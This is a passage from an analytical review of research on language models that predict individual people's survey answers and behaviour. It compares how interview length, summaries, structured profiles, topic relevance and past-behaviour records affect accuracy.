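A relevant quotation may also have had no influence on the prediction. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews research showing that a model's written reasoning can be convincing yet omit factors critical to the answer. In a simulated experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking for a rationale before the answer changed between one-fifth and more than one-third of the main choices, depending on the model.

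Models are also unreliable at judging how well their claims about a person are supported. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and asked for things like a dating profile or a description of the user's flat. A separate model labelled 35–49% of each model's claims about the user as lacking an adequate basis. Qwen3-8B, the worst of the 12, labelled only 13% of its own claims unsupported, while the judge labelled 49% of them unsupported. These rates would probably be lower for survey predictions, because describing a flat without information about it practically requires invention, but they are still a good reason not to accept a model's own account of its evidence.

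This also weakens part of the informed audit. To decide whether GPT-5 had missed a passage or misinterpreted it, the auditor checked whether GPT-5 had quoted it. But GPT-5 could quote at most two short passages per prediction, and it may have used others. It is therefore uncertain which errors came from missed passages, passages not combined, or wrong inferences, even where the two auditors agree. The blind audit does not have this problem because it does not use GPT-5's citations.

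A better test is to change the transcript and run the prediction again. If GPT-5 cites Nora's rule about never lending to relatives, researchers could delete the rule, or reverse it to say she often lends to them, and see whether the prediction changes. Deletion alone can mislead if she expresses the same view elsewhere in the interview. Su and colleagues recommend tests of this kind over checking citations. A passage can influence a prediction and still make it worse, so researchers would also have to compare accuracy with and without such passages across many people to find out whether they help.

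## Which added material helps: length, summaries, structure and similar questions

Park and colleagues reran their survey predictions with altered transcripts, although they did not select passages by relevance. In one test, they deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the equivalent of 96 minutes from a two-hour interview. In another, they had a language model rewrite each transcript as bullet points.

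| Input | Survey accuracy | Share of the interview's gain over demographics | Personality correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Random fifth of the transcript | 67.1% | 74% | 0.80 |
| Bullet-point summary | 68.7% | 92% | 0.82 |
| Full transcript | 69.4% | 100% | 0.83 |

With a fifth of the transcript, the model gained 6.7 points over demographics alone, about three quarters of the 9.0 points it gained with the whole interview.

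### A random fifth is not a short interview

A random fifth of a long interview still covers nearly every subject in the full interview, so the test doesn't show that a 24-minute interview would have done almost as well. The scripted questions and follow-ups make roughly 18 exchanges for each of about ten subjects. If each exchange has a 20% chance of being kept, the chance that a subject disappears completely is 0.8¹⁸, or about 2%. An interviewer with only 24 minutes who started with the person's life story might never get to politics.

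People also repeat themselves in long interviews. A fact that comes up in k separate exchanges survives with probability 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 20% for a fact mentioned once and 67% for one mentioned five times. If the interview's whole gain came from equally useful facts, mentioned equally often, each would have to come up about six times for three quarters of the gain to remain. Some facts probably do come up that often, such as a disability, which can come up when someone talks about work, money, health and family.

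Different facts can also give the model much the same information. Once the model has been told that someone goes to church every week, adding that they pray every day tells it little more. Park and colleagues similarly hypothesize that further details matter little once the model has information relevant to the question.

A real 24-minute interview could be better than a random fifth of a longer one, because its designer could keep the most useful questions. In Wang, Wu and Zeevi's study of adaptive querying, a fixed list of 20 well-chosen survey questions gave slightly better predictions than all 86. The short interview could also be worse, because the random fifth includes remarks people made after talking for an hour or more, when they may have been more open. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to short and long interviews.

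Deleting four fifths of a two-hour interview in the American study lost 2.3 points. In the dilemma study by Su and colleagues, the interval for the effect of adaptive follow-ups ran from −1.7 to +2.7 points, so its three to five follow-ups could have helped as much as that deleted material. But a gain that large is unlikely, because the whole dilemma interview probably added no more than about 4 points. If the follow-ups supplied a quarter of that, as the deleted material did in the American study, they would add only about one point.

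### People who say more

Su and colleagues also checked whether people with longer transcripts were easier to predict, and found that they were not. The rank correlation between transcript length and accuracy was 0.07 with the full transcript, −0.08 with the core answers and −0.07 with the summary. With 46 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.3, so a modest relationship is still possible. The comparison is also between different people, and those who talk at length may have more complicated views, which could hide a benefit from the extra words.

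The blind audit found evidence on more of the dilemmas in longer transcripts (a correlation of 0.51), but such evidence did not make people easier to predict.

The gain in accuracy from the follow-ups tended to be somewhat larger for people who gave longer answers to them (correlation 0.30, p = 0.05), which hints that length can matter. Since the average gain was close to zero, this would mean that follow-ups helped slightly when answers were long and hurt slightly when they were short. The result is borderline and comes from an exploratory analysis, so we shouldn't put much weight on it.

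*Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used interviews with staff of after-school programmes to predict their answers to a questionnaire about why they exercise. Accuracy varied from person to person, and here too the researchers relate the variation to how relevant the interview was rather than how long. The interview's content also affected accuracy more than demographic information did. Like the correlations of Su and colleagues, the result on length compares different people, so it doesn't show how accuracy would change if the same person said more.

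### Giving the model more of the same person's text

A better test gradually adds more text from the same person. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) did this with Facebook posts in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They had four models answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as the person who wrote the posts, then compared the resulting trait scores with that person's own. The main analysis covered 125 people, whose posts had a median length of 867 words.

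To test length, the researchers gave GPT-4 growing portions of the six longest texts. As the portions grew, its errors shrank for some people and traits, stayed flat for others, and sometimes grew on neuroticism. The three smaller open models, tested only on the longest text, were more erratic. One of them, Gemma, stopped giving valid answers beyond about 3,500 words because the prompt no longer fitted.

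Six texts are too few to estimate an average effect of length, and all four models are old. Facebook posts are also a poor substitute for an interview, since nobody asked the people writing them to describe themselves. These results are therefore weak evidence on whether a longer interview would help a current model.

Another of their tests better shows why extra text may fail to help. The researchers gave the models the person's actual trait scores instead of text and asked for matching questionnaire answers. This should be easy, but only GPT-4 used the scores convincingly, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. A model that can't turn a known trait score into suitable answers won't benefit much from more text about that trait. Current models may well do better.

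Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, varied the length of actual interviews. A chatbot interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, with 8 to 20 questions and answers per interview. The researchers then tested two kinds of prediction:

- **Current beliefs.** The model predicts, for example, whether the person thinks that more accurate technology would raise or lower support for cameras.
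- **Changes of belief.** The model predicts how the person's opinion would change under new conditions, such as keeping the footage for only two days. It also predicts how much various reasons would matter to them. A prediction counts as correct if it falls within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale.

With five questions and answers in the prompt, accuracy was 71.1% for current beliefs and 66.2% for changes of belief. With the whole interview, accuracy on current beliefs was 5.2 points higher, but this gain is uncertain because the interval was wide and the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of lengths tested. Extra material had almost no effect on accuracy for changes of belief, which changed by at most one point at any length, with intervals within 2.7 points of zero.

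Su and colleagues cite this study for "non-monotonic returns to context", which would mean that accuracy sometimes falls as the prompt gets longer. The average results in the current version don't show a clear fall, and the evidence for one comes mostly from individual results. In 43% of person-topic combinations, transcript length made no difference to predicted changes of belief. In the rest, a shorter transcript was usually best, and the complete transcript alone was best for only 2 of the 54 people on each topic. But there were only eight or nine questions about belief change per person and topic, so one lucky prediction could decide which length came out best.

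Li and colleagues' experiments with altered transcripts are more convincing. Removing or moving the most informative exchanges reduced accuracy more than replacing later, uninformative ones with unrelated text. Many participants gave their main reasons early and then elaborated on them. On two of the topics, longer transcripts also made the model more confident in its wrong predictions.

Something similar seems to happen with survey records. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Florès (2026) examined simulated respondents built from up to 500 of each person's answers in the Twin-2K-500 panel. A few profile variables predicted the simulated answers better than the real people's answers. The models apparently relied too heavily on those variables.

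Longer context did help in Kinzinger and Hartmann's study of a German household panel, but the added answers came from the same survey as the test questions.

### Summaries

Park and colleagues tested whether the model relied on people's way of speaking by giving it bullet-point summaries that kept the facts but removed the original wording. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so vocabulary and style can't account for much of the interview's value.

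Summaries of survey records seem to do less well. Ye and colleagues report that in the original Twin-2K-500 tests, a summary of each person's answers was less accurate than the full record. A plausible reason is that a survey record is already compressed, since each answer is a single choice. A summary that replaces twenty answers with "values security and tradition" loses the one that might have shown how the person would answer a test question. An interview has more words that can be cut without losing information, because people take several sentences to say what would fit in one.

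Su and colleagues conclude from three 2026 studies (Kinzinger and Hartmann; Ye and colleagues; Pourtaheri and Zareei) that, in general, raw history works better than summaries and structure matters more than volume. The first claim is too strong. Park and colleagues' interview summaries predicted answers almost as well as the full transcripts, and in Su and colleagues' own study the difference between the summary and the full transcript was well within the margin of error. Ye and colleagues also found a kind of summary that works better than the raw record.

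### A profile in three parts

Ye and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each person's survey record as a profile with three parts:

- **Background** covers who the person is, what they know and what they believe.
- **Decision procedure** describes how they reason, including how much they enjoy thinking, how they cope with uncertainty and which mistakes they made on the cognitive tests.
- **Evaluation** describes what they value, including their budget, their attitudes to risk and waiting, and what they had said they would pay for things.

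The test of the profiles covered 100 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel and used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini. Each person had 120 scored items, 80 from experiments on biases in judgement and 40 asking whether they would buy a product at a given price. Accuracy was higher with the three-part profile than with the raw record, by 1.27 points for nano and 1.19 for mini.

Shorter prompts could explain this, so the researchers also had the same model write a free-form profile of the same length for each person. They then added and removed parts of the structured profile. The table gives the differences in percentage points, and asterisks mark those that are statistically significant.

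| Comparison | All items, nano | All items, mini | Prices, nano | Prices, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts minus free-form profile | +1.05* | +0.57 | +2.15* | +1.38* |
| Adding evaluation to the other two parts | +1.44* | +1.22* | +3.40* | +2.60* |
| Adding decision procedure to the other two parts | +0.59 | −0.17 | +1.00 | −0.38 |

The evaluation part accounts for most of the benefit, and nearly all of it comes from the price questions. The gain of 3.4 points on those questions is between one and two more correct answers out of 40. Removing the section headings while leaving the text unchanged had no detectable effect, so the benefit did not come from a neater layout.

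Letting the extracting model speculate more freely about the person made no detectable difference either. At the most permissive setting, it was told to "infer aggressively" and to predict which biases the person would show. Those predictions went into the decision-procedure part, so that part should have helped with the 80 items on biases. Adding only that part to the background improved accuracy on those items by 0.59 points with nano and not at all with mini.

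The overall gains depend heavily on how the researchers weighted the questions. The price questions make up a third of the items but are only one of the 17 tasks. When every task counts equally, only mini's gain over the raw record remains significant. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Adding the evaluation part changed nano's accuracy by −0.06 points on the 80 bias items and +3.40 points on the 40 price items, which averages to about 1.1 points over all 120 items, but the published figure is 1.44.

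I would therefore describe this less as a success for structure than as a success for relevance.

The evaluation part includes what people had said they would pay for other things, and most of the gain came from questions about what they would pay.

### Material close to the question

Relevance also explains results from other studies. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) cites a finding by Hu and Collier (2024) that personal attributes improve simulations only modestly on average, and help most when they explain differences in people's answers to the question being asked. Park and colleagues likewise suggest that survey records predicted attitudes well because surveys are designed to measure attitudes.

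Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the wrong interview, either one from the same person on a different topic or one from a different person on the right topic.

| Input | Current beliefs | Changes of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Same person, same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Same person, different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| Different person, same topic | – | 39.3% |
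| Majority answer, no model | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Participants' retest | 84.8% | 85.7% |

An interview about surveillance cameras barely helped the model predict the same person's views on zoning. For current beliefs, it was no better than demographics. An interview with another person on the topic of the question didn't help predict changes of belief. The model therefore needs information about the individual that relates to the subject of the question.

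The benefit of the right interview is smaller when measured against the majority answer, which easily beats the demographic prompt. The interview improves on the majority answer by 9 points for current beliefs and 5 for changes. The retest figures come from only 13 people.

Some test questions are also very close to what participants said in their interviews. In the paper's example, the participant tells the chatbot that people will oppose a system they can't trust. The model must then predict whether this person thinks more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. The researchers removed direct answers from the input, but in this example the model only has to restate a view the person has just expressed.

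### Past behaviour

Records of people's earlier behaviour may be more relevant to predicting what they do than anything they say about themselves. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tested models on real users' activity on online services, including liking and sharing. The researchers compared predictions made with the user's own history, with no history, and with another user's history. They scored the predictions by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks what happened above what didn't, with guessing scoring 0.5.

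Qwen3-235B scored 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 without it and 0.49 with another user's. A second Qwen model scored 0.69, 0.53 and 0.52 in the same three conditions. Without the history, the models did little better than guessing, even though they still had the user's demographic profile and a description of the current situation.

This benefit is much clearer than that of most interviews, but it may partly reflect simple habits. Someone who has liked half of the posts they saw will probably like many of the next ones, and a count of past actions would predict that too. A fair test of the language model would include such a count as a baseline.

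### One answer to a similar task

Deng and colleagues added a person's reaction to similar advertising to the prompt. To predict someone's ratings of one mailer, they gave the model that person's five ratings of the other mailer and the accompanying explanation. They did the same for the two commercials and the two ranking tasks. The test covered the 139 people who had spoken to the AI interviewer, and the prompt also contained the interview, demographics and questionnaire.

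Rating accuracy rose from 0.743 to 0.787, meaning that the average error fell from 1.03 to 0.85 points on the five-point scale. This is nearly four times the gain from adding the interview and questionnaire to demographics in the same group. Ranking agreement rose only from 0.348 to 0.370, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

Deng and colleagues suggest that the extra ratings show the model how positively a person tends to judge advertising. This would help it predict ratings of another mailer, but not a ranking, because even someone who likes every claim has to put one last. The two ranking tasks were also less alike than the two mailer tasks. Participants rated both mailers on the same five statements, but ranked one set of claims by appeal and a different set by how worrying they were. Knowing which benefit a person finds most appealing may therefore be of little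 help in predicting which drawback worries them most.

If the model is mainly learning how generously someone rates things, a simpler method might do as well. A researcher could use the person's ratings of the first mailer as predictions for the second, or add the person's usual deviation from the average to the second mailer's average rating. The language model is worth using only if it predicts better than these methods, for instance by using someone's complaint about a cluttered design to predict that they will prefer the simpler mailer.

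*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three language models with two baselines that relied on how similar the questions were in meaning. The language models received about 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers to a survey on automated vehicles and predicted the rest. Across two such surveys, they generally did better than the baselines and gained more from additional answers, so they were not just matching similar questions. But on one survey, the baselines did equally well when only 20% of the answers were available.

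A question can resemble the target in form and still be too different to improve predictions. The fixed follow-ups in the dilemma study asked people about a compromise they had been forced to make, or a rule they lived by and a time they broke it. These questions are much closer to a dilemma than one about childhood, but they didn't measurably improve accuracy. Su and colleagues propose a closer match, using short scenarios with the same structure as the decisions to be predicted and questions about what the person did in such situations. Nobody has yet shown that this improves predictions for dilemmas.

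### When prediction becomes asking the question

The closer the added material is to the target answer, the less accuracy shows about the model's ability to predict. In the extreme case, the material is the person's earlier answer to the same question, which is often an excellent guide to their next one, but a researcher who has it hardly needs a language model. Deng and colleagues did something similar by giving the model each person's explanation of the response it had to predict. They call this a benchmark and not a genuine prediction, because the explanation exists only after the person has responded.

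Timing is one test of whether a prediction is real. If a company could have collected the material before the new mailer existed, using it to predict reactions to that mailer passes the test, however similar the earlier mailer was. The same is true when a survey record includes a question about sex between teenagers and the target is a view of sex before marriage. The model still has to infer one from the other, although the result doesn't show how well it would do on a subject the record never covers.

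A question asked later does not test inference if it only rewords an earlier one. Someone who has said they attend church every week has already answered a later question about how often they go to religious services. Researchers should report such questions separately from those that require an inference.

Asking someone to rate a similar mailer takes about as much effort as asking them to rate the target, so a company with a single new mailer should show people that mailer. Asking about similar mailers is useful when the model can use each answer for many predictions. A company with fifty mailers to compare could show each person two, have the model predict the other 48, and check a few of those predictions against real ratings.
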